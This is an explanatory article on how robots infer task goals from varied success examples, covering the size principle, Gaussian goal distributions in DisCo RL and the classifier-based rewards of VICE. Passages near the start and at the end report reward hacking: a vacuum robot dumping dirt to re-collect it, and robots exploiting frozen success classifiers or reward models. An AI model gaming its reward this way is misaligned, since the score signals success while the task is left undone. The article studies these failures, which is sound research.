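# Learning what matters in a task from varied examples of success

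## What does a set of success examples say that one goal image does not?

In learning from success examples, the user gives a robot or other learning system a collection of pictures, or other records of the world, in which the task is already done. The system has to work out from these what counts as done, then find a way to achieve it. Roboticists adopted this approach as an alternative to programming a numerical score for each new task. If the pictures differ in lighting, background and object placement, the system can in principle discover that those differences do not matter, which it could not learn from a single picture.

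In reinforcement learning, an *agent*, such as a robot arm and the program that drives it, learns by trial and error. The *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, and the *observation* is the part of it that reaches the agent's sensors, here usually a camera image. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. After each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A *classifier* is a model that sorts its inputs into classes. A *success classifier* takes an observation and estimates the probability that the task is done, and engineers can turn that estimate into a reward. For example, *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots assembly tasks such as peg insertion, trains one success classifier per task and sets the reward to 1 when the estimate exceeds 0.85 and to 0 otherwise.

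### Why the reward is hard to write

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, with only 84-by-84-pixel colour images as input. A person can easily see whether the mug is in place, but a programmer who wants to reward the robot for it must write software that finds the mug and coaster in the image, then define success in terms of their positions. Learning directly from images should make such a perception system unnecessary.

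The other option is to measure success with extra hardware, but hardware installed for one task doesn't help with the next. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists what earlier projects installed for this purpose: a thermal camera or a scale for pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle.

Some conditions can't be measured at all. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) mentions whether a room is clean and whether a door is "sufficiently shut". Rewarding something easier to measure can leave the task undone. Singh's team wanted a robot arm to drape a cloth over a box, and tried rewarding it for bringing its gripper to the right point in space. The gripper went straight there, but the cloth did not end up on the box. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues,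 2018) repeats an older textbook example, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for picking up dirt can earn more reward by dumping the dirt and collecting it again.

### One photograph fits many goals

The user could instead show the robot a photograph of the mug on the coaster. The photograph also includes a bright lamp, a blue tablecloth and a gripper resting to the left of the mug. Success depends on the mug's place on the coaster, which is a *task-relevant feature*, and not on the lamp, the cloth or the gripper, which are *nuisance features*. Nothing in the photograph indicates which features are relevant to the task.

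A goal is rarely one exact state. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as an equivalence set of world states, a group of states that are equally good because some variables do not matter. Costinescu and Burschka (2025), in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge*, give the example of a person who moves a mug to another table. The person may want the mug exactly half full and somewhere near its present spot, but may not care where the table is. Each property can have a fixed value, an allowed range or no restriction, and the final scene alone does not show which. Their system therefore compares the scenes before and after and asks the user. It needed ten questions to specify the goal for a bowl with the right amount of milk in it.

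A goal image can specify both too much and too little. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (Bui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls goal images "often over-specified", while *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) warns that they may be underspecified, for example when an object's proper place is out of view. A photograph includes irrelevant details of the lamp but doesn't show what belongs inside a closed drawer. If a robot pursues a goal image in the crudest way, by reducing the pixel-by-pixel difference between it and the current view, a change of lamp can easily outweigh a misplaced mug.

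A written prompt can specify which features of a picture matter. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a model that handles both images and text receives one picture from before the task and one from after it, and must judge a third. The prompt tells it to ignore the target's absolute position and the position of the robot arm. General models like this have become good at judging success. In *TOPReward* (2026), one with no training on success labels scored successful robot attempts above failed ones about 96.5 percent of the time. Some systems still use a single goal image. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a pretrained robot policy that puts a bottle in front of a green block or on top of a purple one depending only on the goal image. Such systems rely on earlier training or a sentence from the user to determine which features matter. A set of success examples can convey this through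 the pictures themselves.

### Adding photographs

Suppose a small version of the task has four features. A *reading* of the task is a list of the features that must keep the value they had in the first photograph. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 readings. They range from "everything must match" to an empty list, under which any state counts as success. With each new success photograph, the learner rules out every reading that the photograph contradicts.

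| Photograph | Mug | Lamp | Gripper | Cloth | Readings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on coaster | bright | left | blue | 16 |
| 2 | on coaster | dim | left | blue | 8 |
| 3 | on coaster | bright | right | blue | 4 |

Photograph 2 rules out all eight readings that require a bright lamp, and photograph 3 rules out the remaining ones that require the gripper on the left. That leaves four readings, which require only the mug on the coaster, only a blue cloth, both, or nothing.

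All three photographs show the mug on the coaster because the task requires it, while the lamp and gripper vary. The photographs also share the blue cloth, but only because the user took them at the same table. A learner that keeps whatever the examples have in common will treat the mug, lamp and gripper correctly, but it will wrongly treat the cloth as part of the task because the cloth is as constant in these pictures as the coaster. If the learned judgment of success then relies on the cloth, the cloth has become a *shortcut*, a nuisance feature that happened to predict success in the training data. The user could prevent this by adding one photograph taken on a white cloth, but not by adding a hundred more on the blue cloth.

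A hundred similar examples of success could even do harm, because they can make too narrow a reading of the task seem more likely. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied the same problem in people learning a new word from examples, in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Three more Dalmatians fit all three meanings, but "Dalmatian" now seems the better guess, because seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered every dog. If the four examples were instead a Labrador, a golden retriever, a poodle and a basset hound, "dog" would become more likely. In their experiments, both adults and four-year-old children generalised in line with this account.

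The authors put the intuition into a formula that they call the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the true concept, the probability of seeing *n* particular examples *X* under a hypothesis *h* that contains them all is

p(*X* | *h*) = (1 / size(*h*))ⁿ,

and it is zero if *h* leaves any of them out. Smaller hypotheses that still fit therefore gain on larger ones with every example.

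Suppose the mug can stand in ten places, one of them the coaster, and the lamp, gripper and cloth can each take two values. That makes 80 states. The empty reading, which accepts everything, covers all 80, "mug on the coaster" covers 8, and "mug on the coaster and blue cloth" covers 4. Three photographs are (80/8)³ = 1,000 times as probable under the coaster reading as under the empty one. This helps because success examples can never contradict the empty reading. But the three photographs are also (8/4)³ = 8 times as probable if the blue cloth is part of the goal. After 80 photographs on one cloth, the factor is 2⁸⁰, roughly 10²⁴, and a learner would conclude that the cloth matters unless it had an extremely strong prior belief that tablecloths are irrelevant.

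The conclusion follows only if the examples are random draws, a condition that Xu and Tenenbaum themselves attach to the principle. A user who owns one tablecloth has not drawn cloths at random, and a learner that knew this would not treat the repeated cloth as evidence about the goal. Learners can also rule out overly broad readings by contrasting the success examples with *comparison states*, usually from the agent's own experience. For example, if the learner can treat a view of the mug beside the coaster, on the blue cloth, as a failure, it can rule out "the cloth must be blue" as the whole goal.

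### What to achieve, without how

A success example contains no actions, whereas a *demonstration*, which imitation learning copies, records each step of a performance, usually with the movements that produced it. To give a demonstration, a person typically has to steer the robot by remote control or move its arm by hand, but they can give a success example by setting the mug on the coaster and taking a picture. Fu and colleagues describe the difference as showing what outcome is wanted instead of how to reach it. The user doesn't have to be good at the task. Eysenbach notes that a clumsy user can look back over many attempts and pick out the few moments when the task happened to be solved.

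But with only success examples, the agent must find the way to the goal by itself. Success examples and demonstrations are also not interchangeable, because most moments of a demonstration are not successes. While the gripper is still moving towards the mug, for example, the task is not done. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, found that their method, which learns to predict future success by recursive classification, fails when given full expert demonstrations instead of success examples.

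The same paper calls the problem *example-based control* and defines it as the search for a policy that makes future success most probable when the agent has success examples but no reward function. (Event-based control, the framework of Fu and colleagues, also treats success as an event whose probability the agent should raise.) If the user supplies exactly one success state, such as a single goal image, the problem becomes *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to reach a given goal state.

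In *DisCo RL*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) show that a single goal state cannot express some tasks. A robot packing items into a box, for example, must place them correctly relative to the box, wherever the box is. The same applies to the mug and the coaster. If the coaster's place on the table varies between photographs, the learner can rule out a fixed spot for the mug and keep the relation between the two. Designers of goal-conditioned systems often remove irrelevant variables from the goal by hand, which works when the state is a short list of named quantities. An image has no separate variable for the lamp, so they cannot remove it this way.

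Singh and colleagues gave their robot success photographs of a book in either of two open slots on a shelf, and the trained policy usually put the book into whichever was nearer. With one goal image, it would have put the book in the same slot every time. Eysenbach and colleagues built a simulated reaching task in which the size of the target object changes from one attempt to the next. The agent cannot alter the size, so it can never reproduce any of the examples it has seen, but their method still learned the task. Rival methods that had the same success examples also made progress, though more slowly, so the result is not due to one algorithm alone.

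### Two assumptions

All of this assumes that the nuisance features vary within the set, which they seldom do by themselves. Someone who takes eighty photographs in one sitting will move the mug but leave the lamp, the cloth and the camera as they were. When Xie and colleagues collected training pictures of object arrangements, they placed the robot arm at random in each one, because its position does not affect success, and added unrelated objects to about a third of them. They could vary these features deliberately because they already knew what should not matter.

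It also assumes that the learner treats features that vary across the examples as irrelevant. The elimination in the table does this by construction, since a reading could only require a feature's original value or ignore the feature. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that without some such restriction, when every possible set of states is an equally plausible goal, the best-scoring set consists of exactly the examples, and the learner does not generalise. In the real mug experiment, the robot succeeded in none of the ten trials when it had only eighty success photographs, but in all ten when the same method could also ask a person 25 yes-or-no questions during training. Singh and colleagues observe that a method with a fixed set of success examples typically needs a large set to avoid overfitting, which is learning the peculiarities of particular pictures instead of the condition they share.

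Even a learner that does generalise can generalise too far. The photographs may show the mug a centimetre left or right of the coaster's centre, and a shift that small doesn't matter. But the learner might conclude that a ten-centimetre shift doesn't matter either, even though it would put the mug on the tablecloth.

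## How can the spread of the examples show what to ignore?

Elimination, as in the table of lamps and cloths, either keeps a feature or rules it out. This works for a lamp that is either bright or dim, but positions vary by degrees, so a learner can instead measure how much each position varies across the examples and allow about that much variation. If the mug in the photographs is always within about a centimetre of the coaster's centre, while the gripper appears all over the table, the learner will treat a ten-centimetre shift of the mug as a failure and mostly ignore the same shift of the gripper.

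### Constraints in repeated demonstrations

Roboticists first used this idea with demonstrations. In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Calinon, Guenter and Billard taught a small humanoid to move a chess queen, carry a bucket to a particular place and bring a piece of sugar to its mouth. A teacher moved the robot's arms through each task four to seven times. A program then estimated how much the hands' position, and their position relative to the object, varied between demonstrations at each moment of the task.

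In the bucket task, the hands' position relative to the bucket hardly varied between examples while the robot was taking hold of it. At the end, their absolute position hardly varied, because the bucket always went to the same spot. The program could therefore infer that the hands had to follow the bucket first and then reach a fixed place, although nobody had stated either rule.

To repeat the task with the bucket somewhere new, the program searched for the movement with the smallest weighted deviation from the generalised demonstration. Calinon and colleagues used the inverse of the covariance matrix as the weights, so a deviation counted more where the demonstrations agreed closely. For a single quantity, the weight is 1 divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (the "spread" in what follows).

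Research on human movement suggests why low variation should mark what matters. *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026) applies optimal feedback control theory to machines that share control with a person. According to this theory, people strongly correct deviations that threaten their goal and tolerate the rest, so their movements vary less in the dimensions that matter. A dimension can matter only at certain moments. When a hand reaches for a target, drifting sideways does no harm halfway there but spoils the movement near the end.

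Success photographs contain no movements to correct, but the user's selection has a similar effect. The user leaves out any picture of the mug beside the coaster but includes pictures with the gripper in odd places. With both movements and photographs, the inference depends on the teacher. Calinon and colleagues note that an expert explores the variations a task allows, while a naive user may show the task several times in the same way, so that the low variation reflects the user's habits as well as the task.

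### A Gaussian over success states

DisCo RL, short for distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning, applies the same weighting to success examples. Nasiriany and colleagues give the agent a *goal distribution* instead of a goal state. This distribution assigns a high probability density to states that resemble the examples. The simplest version is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has a mean μ, which lists the average value of each feature, and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds each feature's variance, and the other entries record how each pair of features varies together. The learner picks the μ and Σ that make the examples most probable, which for a Gaussian are the average and covariance of the examples.

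The reward for a state *s* is the logarithm of its density, without the constant terms:

r(*s*) = −½ (*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ)

If the features vary independently, this is a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the feature's squared deviation from its average, multiplied by −1/2 and by a weight of 1/spread². The table shows this calculation for the mug task, using invented figures and a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

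| Feature | Spread in the examples | Weight | Deviation | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug's offset from coaster | 0.5 cm | 4 | 2 cm | 8 |
| Gripper's position | 20 cm | 0.0025 | 20 cm | 0.5 |
| Lamp's brightness | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 50 |

The learner weights the mug and the gripper as the user would want, without being told which one matters. A misplaced mug lowers the reward far more than a gripper on the other side of the table does. The reward does peak at the average, however, so a mug half a centimetre off centre lowers it by 0.5 even though the user would call the task done. The learner gives the lamp far too much weight, 2,500 times the mug's, because the lamp never changed while the user was taking the photographs. As a result, a slightly dimmer lamp lowers the reward as much as a mug five centimetres out of place.

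The square root of the quadratic expression in the reward, without the −½, is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the mean in spreads instead of centimetres. A single goal state is the extreme case in which every spread is zero, and a feature that the agent should ignore entirely has an unlimited spread. Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, treat ordinary goals as special cases of distributions too. They also use the spread to represent the robot's uncertainty about where its goal is, for example when it has to intercept a moving target that it sees through noisy sensors. The same Gaussian with a spread of 20 cm can therefore mean that any position within that range will do, or that only one will do and the robot doesn't know which. The first meaning is the natural one for success examples, because the user has accepted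 every position in the set.

In principle, a goal distribution can represent any reward r(*s*) that depends on the state, because the logarithm of a density proportional to e^r(*s*) equals the reward up to a constant. This generality requires allowing distributions of any shape. A Gaussian can only express rewards that fall off quadratically from an average state.

### The mug near the coaster, wherever the coaster is

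The table above made things easy by listing the mug's offset from the coaster as a feature. A robot's state is more likely to list the two positions separately, and if the user moves the coaster around between photographs, both positions vary widely. Suppose the coaster's position along the table has a spread of 10 cm, and the mug always sits on it with a spread of 0.5 cm. The covariance matrix, in square centimetres, is then:

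| Σ | Coaster | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| **Coaster** | 100 | 100 |
| **Mug** | 100 | 100.25 |

Going by the diagonal alone, neither object matters, since each would have a weight of about 0.01. The off-diagonal 100 records that they move together, and it changes the inverse completely:

| Σ⁻¹ | Coaster | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| **Coaster** | 4.01 | −4 |
| **Mug** | −4 | 4 |

If *c* and *m* are the distances of the coaster and the mug from their average positions, the reward works out as

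r = −½ [4(*m* − *c*)² + 0.01*c*²].

The gap between the two objects now has the weight of 4, and the coaster's own position has a weight of only 0.01. If both objects are 10 cm to the right of their averages, the agent loses 0.5. If only the mug is, the agent loses 200. A learner that kept just the diagonal would lose about 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it would score better with the mug off the coaster.

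The variance of each feature taken separately is therefore a poor measure of relevance. Relevance depends on whether some *combination* of features stays nearly constant across the examples. *Shades of Success* (2026), a method for judging how well a robot has handled an object, looks for such combinations. It computes the covariance across demonstrations at each stage of a task and finds its eigenvectors, the uncorrelated directions in which the demonstrations vary. For the matrix above, these are roughly "both objects move together", with a spread of 14 cm, and "the objects move apart", with a spread of 0.35 cm. The second is the constraint because it varies so little. The number of constrained directions can change during the task, as it did with the bucket.

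### Setting small entries to zero

With only a few dozen examples, some features will vary together by chance. Across 30 examples, two unrelated features will typically show a correlation of around 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. A learner that relied on this correlation might learn that the gripper should be further left when the blue block is further forward. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore set every entry of Σ⁻¹ with an absolute value below 0.25 to zero. In the first table, this removes the gripper's 0.0025 and leaves the mug's 4 and the lamp's 10,000.

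Pong (2021), in *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the full recipe:

1. Add a little random noise to the examples.
2. If the largest variance in any direction is more than 100 times the smallest, add the same amount to every variance until the ratio is no more than 100.
3. Invert the matrix and divide it by its largest entry, so that the largest becomes 1.
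4. Set entries below 0.25 to zero.

A feature therefore drops out when its weight is less than a quarter of the largest weight. For two features with equal spreads, the rescaled off-diagonal entry has the same size as their correlation, so step 4 deletes correlations weaker than 0.25. With 30 examples, this removes about four in five chance correlations between unrelated features.

But a relative threshold makes an accidental constant more dangerous. Without step 2, the lamp's 10,000 would become 1, the mug's 4 would become 0.0004, and the mug would drop out of the goal. With step 2, whether the mug stays in the goal depends on what else is in the state, even something irrelevant like the gripper. The gripper's variance of 400 is so large that the program has to add about 4 to every variance, which is much more than the difference between the lamp's variance and the mug's. The lamp and the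 mug therefore get weights of 1 and 0.94, and the gripper drops out. If the state had contained only the mug and the lamp, the program would have added 0.002. The lamp would still have a weight of 1, but the mug would have 0.01, and step 4 would delete the mug.

Deleting entries one at a time can also make the formula reward states far from the mean. For example, diagonal weights of 1 and 0.2 with an off-diagonal entry of −0.4 form a valid inverse covariance for two features. If the threshold removes the 0.2 but keeps the −0.4, the reward keeps rising as the state moves away from the mean in some directions.

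These problems may not have affected the tests with coordinates, because the state consisted mostly of positions in the same units and the examples varied everything that didn't matter.

### Several good places, and pictures

A Gaussian has only one peak, at the average of the examples. For the book that could go into either of two slots, that peak lies between them, so the agent would earn its highest reward for holding the book against the divider. For such tasks, Nasiriany and colleagues use a mixture of four Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance and weight. They tested it on a task where an object could go to any of four places.

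Images are difficult because the listed features are pixels. A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels consists of 6,912 numbers, and a full covariance matrix for them would have almost 24 million distinct entries. The learner therefore uses a *variational autoencoder* to get a shorter description of the image. This is a pair of neural networks. One compresses an image into a few numbers, the *latent variables*, and the other reconstructs the image from them. Pong trained one with 64 latent variables on 5,120 randomly generated images of the robot's workspace, which needed no labels, and then described the goal with 30 success images.

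The compressing network turns each image into a small Gaussian over the latent variables, rather than a point. The learner then fits a single Gaussian with the same mean and variances as all 30 combined. Each variance is the sum of the spread between the images and the network's average uncertainty about a single image, so even a latent variable that never changes has a finite weight.

This Gaussian has variances but no covariances. The goal therefore needs only 128 numbers, but it loses the off-diagonal terms that expressed "mug near coaster". It can capture that relation only if the autoencoder happens to represent it in the latent variables themselves, which its training doesn't require. The image task in the experiments didn't involve such a relation, since the robot only had to move its hand to a fixed location and ignore visual distractions.

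### One policy for many goals

An agent trained on a single reward has to start again when the task changes. A DisCo policy takes the parameters of the goal distribution as input along with the current state, so one policy can pursue many goals. When the user supplies examples of a new task, the learner computes a new μ and Σ and passes them to the policy.

To train such a policy efficiently, Nasiriany and colleagues reuse each attempt for other goals. The program takes a state that the agent reached, makes it the mean of a new goal distribution, and draws the covariance at random from those it has already used. It then recalculates the rewards. An attempt that left the red block in the wrong corner thus becomes practice at putting it in that corner. In their tests, this relabelling sped up learning, and most of the benefit came from changing the mean.

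The learner can also use the covariance matrix to adapt the goal to the current situation. If the coaster is 10 cm to the right of its average position, the standard formula for a conditional Gaussian moves the mug's mean 10 cm to the right as well, with a variance of 100.25 − 100²/100 = 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. *Conditional DisCo RL* uses this conditioning to divide a long task into steps. For each object, the user provides 30 to 50 pairs of states, one with that object in its final place and the other with the whole arrangement finished. From these pairs, the learner can work out what each step should achieve, in order, for an arrangement it has not seen before.

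### Results with 30 to 50 examples

All the experiments took place in simulation. In the first, a robot arm had to put a red block into a tray and ignore three other blocks. The tray started in a different place each time, and it was too heavy and slow-moving for the arm to drag it to the same spot. Pong generated 30 success examples with the red block always in the tray, but with the tray, the other blocks and the hand in random positions. The agent therefore had to learn a relation between two moving objects, as with the mug and the coaster.

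On this task, the four-place task and the image task, DisCo RL often did as well as an agent that received the true reward. It consistently outperformed VICE, an event-based method from Fu and colleagues that trains a success classifier. VICE often failed to learn on these tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that 30 to 50 examples may have been too few for VICE, which its designers developed using hundreds to thousands.

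Pong reports that his version of VICE learned to reach a single state specified by the examples, using a technique against overfitting that let the classifier learn from so few pictures, but struggled with the varied sets. So the variety may have been as much of a problem as the number. A neural network has to learn from 30 examples that the positions of three blocks are irrelevant, whereas fitting a Gaussian requires only the examples' averages and covariances. Every test used between 30 and 50 examples, so the results can't separate the two explanations. The tasks also suited the chosen distributions, and a classifier might well perform as well where the set of successful states has a more complicated shape.

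A second comparison bears more directly on what the agents ignored. In longer tasks, such as moving four blocks into a box, DisCo RL was compared with a goal-conditioned policy whose reward was the negative distance to the complete final state. Pong found that these policies quickly learned to bring the robot's hand to its position in the goal state but did poorly at moving the objects. The hand was the easiest part of the state to get right, and the reward didn't distinguish between it and the blocks. DisCo RL ignored the hand's final position and completed far more of the task. It also had success examples for every step, while the goal-conditioned policy had none. That may explain much of the difference in speed, but not why the goal-conditioned policies learned to position the hand so much better than the blocks.

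### Where the spread misleads

The choice of units affects the repairs but not the reward formula itself. Measured in metres, the gripper's spread is 0.2 and its weight is 25, and a deviation of 0.2 m still gives a penalty of 0.5. But a fixed threshold of 0.25 deletes the gripper's weight in centimetres, which is 0.0025, and keeps its weight in metres. Dividing by the largest entry solves this if the whole state changes from centimetres to metres, but not if the state mixes centimetres with angles or brightness. *Shades of Success* handles mixed units by first converting rotations into metres. It then divides each deviation by the demonstrated spread, so that one tolerance works for every direction, and sets that tolerance so that 95 percent of the measured deviations in the demonstrations fall within it.

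It is harder to say how small a spread must be before it suggests that a feature matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks people about features they seem to have neglected in their demonstrations. The paper notes that a variance that is high for one feature may be normal for another, depending on the feature's natural scale and how much the surroundings affect it. If the room has no windows and the lamp is always on, the room's brightness will hardly vary in any photograph, successful or not. The robot therefore starts from a shortlist of features that a designer, or a language model given a description of the task, has selected as relevant. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the prior knowledge that varied examples were supposed to replace.

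If there are no more examples than state dimensions, Σ has no inverse. Two photographs define a line, three define a plane, and in general *K* examples vary in at most *K* − 1 directions. In every other direction the spread is zero and the weight would be infinite. With 30 images and 64 latent variables, a full covariance matrix estimated from one point per image would have at least 35 such directions. Nasiriany and colleagues avoid this only because they leave out the covariances. Adding a constant to every variance, as in Pong's second step, also makes Σ invertible, but the weights in the directions with no spread then come from the constant rather than the user's examples.

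*K-VIL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses videos of tasks such as pouring tea to pick out the few points on the objects that matter. When it has several videos, it uses the variation between them. A single video has no such variation to measure, so the system relies on the distances between points instead. It also fits curved constraints. In pouring, the kettle's spout has to be at a point above the cup, while the kettle's base follows a curve that controls the tilt. A single Gaussian over the positions would capture only straight-line relations and would blur the curve.

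Taking more photographs fixes a shortage of examples, but it doesn't help when something happens to be the same in all of them, like the blue cloth or the lamp. How much harm the lamp does depends on what the agent can influence and how the reward is used. If the agent can't change the light, the lamp lowers the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does, and the best policy is still to put the mug on the coaster. If the arm can cast a shadow over the scene, the agent may learn to avoid doing so even when that makes it worse at placing the mug. If someone uses the reward to decide whether the task is done, they will count every attempt in the evening as a failure, even when the mug is on the coaster.

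The user has to vary the lamp in more than one photograph for the Gaussian to learn to ignore it, although a single photograph under a dim lamp was enough in the elimination table. If one photograph in thirty is brighter by 0.3, the Gaussian's weight for the lamp falls from 10,000 to about 330, which is still more than eighty times the mug's. If half the photographs are brighter by 0.3, the lamp's weight falls to about 44. The penalty for a dimming of 0.1 is then 0.2, which is less than the penalty for a mug half a centimetre off centre.

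## How does event-based control turn success examples into a reward?

A Gaussian scores a state by its distance from an average example, which suits goals that form one or a few compact clusters. A neural network can learn goals with more complicated shapes. In variational inverse control with events (VICE), Fu and colleagues train a neural network as the success classifier and use the logarithm of its estimated probability of success as the agent's reward. They keep retraining the network on the agent's latest attempts, because an agent that trains against a fixed network tends to find states that the network misclassifies as successes.

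### Reward as the probability of an event

An *event* is a yes-or-no variable, *e*, that equals 1 at a given time step if the desired outcome holds then, for example if the mug is on the coaster. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

r(*s*, *a*) = log p(*e* = 1 | *s*, *a*)

The reward is the natural log of the probability of success, so certain success gives a reward of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. Any ordinary reward with an upper limit fits this form, since a designer can subtract a constant to make its maximum 0 and then treat e^r as a probability, where r is the shifted reward. The agent needs only an estimate of how likely success is, without confirmation that it has succeeded.

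Adding up these rewards over an attempt gives the log-probability that the event occurs at every step. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how this turns choosing actions into an inference problem. The designer supposes that the event occurred and asks which actions probably led to it, rather than which actions earn the most reward. Suppose the robot is equally likely to push left or forward, and the mug ends up on the coaster with probability 0.6 if it pushes left and 0.2 if it pushes forward. If the mug did end up there, the probability that the robot pushed left is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, so the policy pushes left 75 percent of the time. This is a form of *maximum entropy* reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for succeeding.

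For a longer task, a program works backwards from the last step. For each state and action it calculates Q(*s*, *a*), the log-probability that the event will occur as required from then on. It combines the Q-values of all the actions available in a state into

V(*s*) = log ∫ e^Q(*s*, *a*) d*a*

and the policy takes action *a* with probability e^(Q − V).

Taken literally, this inference makes the agent too optimistic, because success may come from luck as well as good actions. Suppose a gentle push always leads to a state with V = −3. A hard shove leads to V = 0 one time in ten and otherwise knocks the mug off the table, where V = −100. The inference averages the probabilities e^V, so the shove scores log 0.1 = −2.3 and beats the push, which is a bad choice if −100 stands for a broken mug. Levine and Fu's team both correct this optimism with *variational inference*. They search for the policy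 whose attempts come closest to the desired ones, while keeping the real probabilities of each action's outcomes. The agent then averages V itself, so the shove scores −90, far below the push's −3.

The correction has a drawback if success is all that matters, because the agent does not strictly maximise the probability of the event. A V of −3 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of success, while the shove succeeds 10 percent of the time. The agent averages logarithms, so it avoids near-certain failures even when this makes success less likely overall.

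The correction does not fix another weakness of the framework. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out that the framework ignores the agent's uncertainty about how the world works, and that algorithms based on it can do badly even on simple tasks. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the same criticism and says the problem arises in tasks that need deep exploration.

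### At every step, at one step or at any step

The designer also has to choose when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues offer three options, which they call queries:

- **ALL:** the event should happen at every time step. This suits tasks like balancing on a unicycle or never hitting another car.
- **AT:** the event should happen at one chosen time step, such as the last.
- **ANY:** the event should happen at least once before the attempt ends.

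In the equations below, E is an average over the possible next states *s*′. For ALL, the program calculates

Q(*s*, *a*) = log p(*e* = 1 | *s*, *a*) + log E[e^V(*s*′)]

and for ANY,

Q(*s*, *a*) = log ( p(*e* = 1 | *s*, *a*) + p(*e* = 0 | *s*, *a*) · E[e^V(*s*′)] )

Under ALL, the event has to happen now and at every later step, so the probabilities multiply. Under ANY, the event can happen now, or not now but later. AT uses the ALL equation but counts the event's probability only at the chosen step.

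The table applies the queries to two invented three-step attempts, with the probability at each step that the mug is on the coaster.

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ALL | AT step 3 | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.712 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.3 | 0.657 |

The ANY calculation for attempt A starts at the last step, where the probability is 0.2. The value is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 at step 2 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.68 = 0.712 at step 1. Attempt A scores higher than attempt B under ANY because of its one high probability, at step 2, but lower under ALL and AT.

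The ANY formula can overestimate success because it treats each step as a separate chance of success, even when the view hasn't changed. ANY seems to suit most tasks with a definite result, like putting a mug on a coaster. But if the mug stands beside the coaster for 50 steps and the network gives that view a success probability of 0.1 each time, the ANY value is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent.

Fu and colleagues compared ALL and ANY on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, using hand-written event probabilities. The block's average distance from the target was about the same under both, but its closest distance was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. Their other test, with a simulated running robot, is hard to interpret because the closest distance they report for ALL, 2.01, is larger than the average distance, 1.33.

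### Why outcomes are enough

A user who has only photographs can't write down the event probabilities, so the system has to learn them. Similarly, *inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations to find a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In control as inference, finding a policy from rewards and finding rewards from behaviour are two queries in the same model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

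Fu and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning is the ALL case. It assumes that the expert makes the event happen at every step, so the learner needs to see every step. The event then has to be something like "the expert is acting well", because "the mug is on the coaster" is false for most of a demonstration. Under AT or ANY, the expert only has to make the event happen at one step, so examples from that step are enough.

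The original algorithm still requires an action with each success state, because it compares actions as well as states. A photograph doesn't include an action, so Singh and colleagues sampled one from the agent's current policy for each photograph.

The network learns by making the user's examples as probable as possible under its model of success. Each update raises the score of the user's examples and lowers the score of samples from the model, which are states and actions that the network currently rates as successful. Drawing these samples directly is difficult with images, but the agent is already trying to reach states that the network scores highly, so its attempts can serve as the samples.

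### What goes wrong when the classifier is frozen

A simpler method is to train a classifier once on pictures of successes and failures, freeze it and use its output as the reward, but the robot can then learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, though the object was not on the marker. The training pictures included no failures of this kind. To prevent this in advance, the user would have to supply failures from every part of the space that the robot could reach.

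An agent can still exploit a classifier that is highly accurate on test pictures. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one failed state in a thousand. It would be about 99.9 percent accurate on a random sample of failures, but an agent that finds a wrongly accepted state can return to it in every attempt. Because reinforcement learning searches for high scores, the agent is much more likely to run into false successes than false failures.

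Larger models have the same problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a frozen general-purpose reward model. The robot's success rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but failures from opening the wrong drawer rose 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. When they rewarded the robot for actually completing the task, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 percent of trials.

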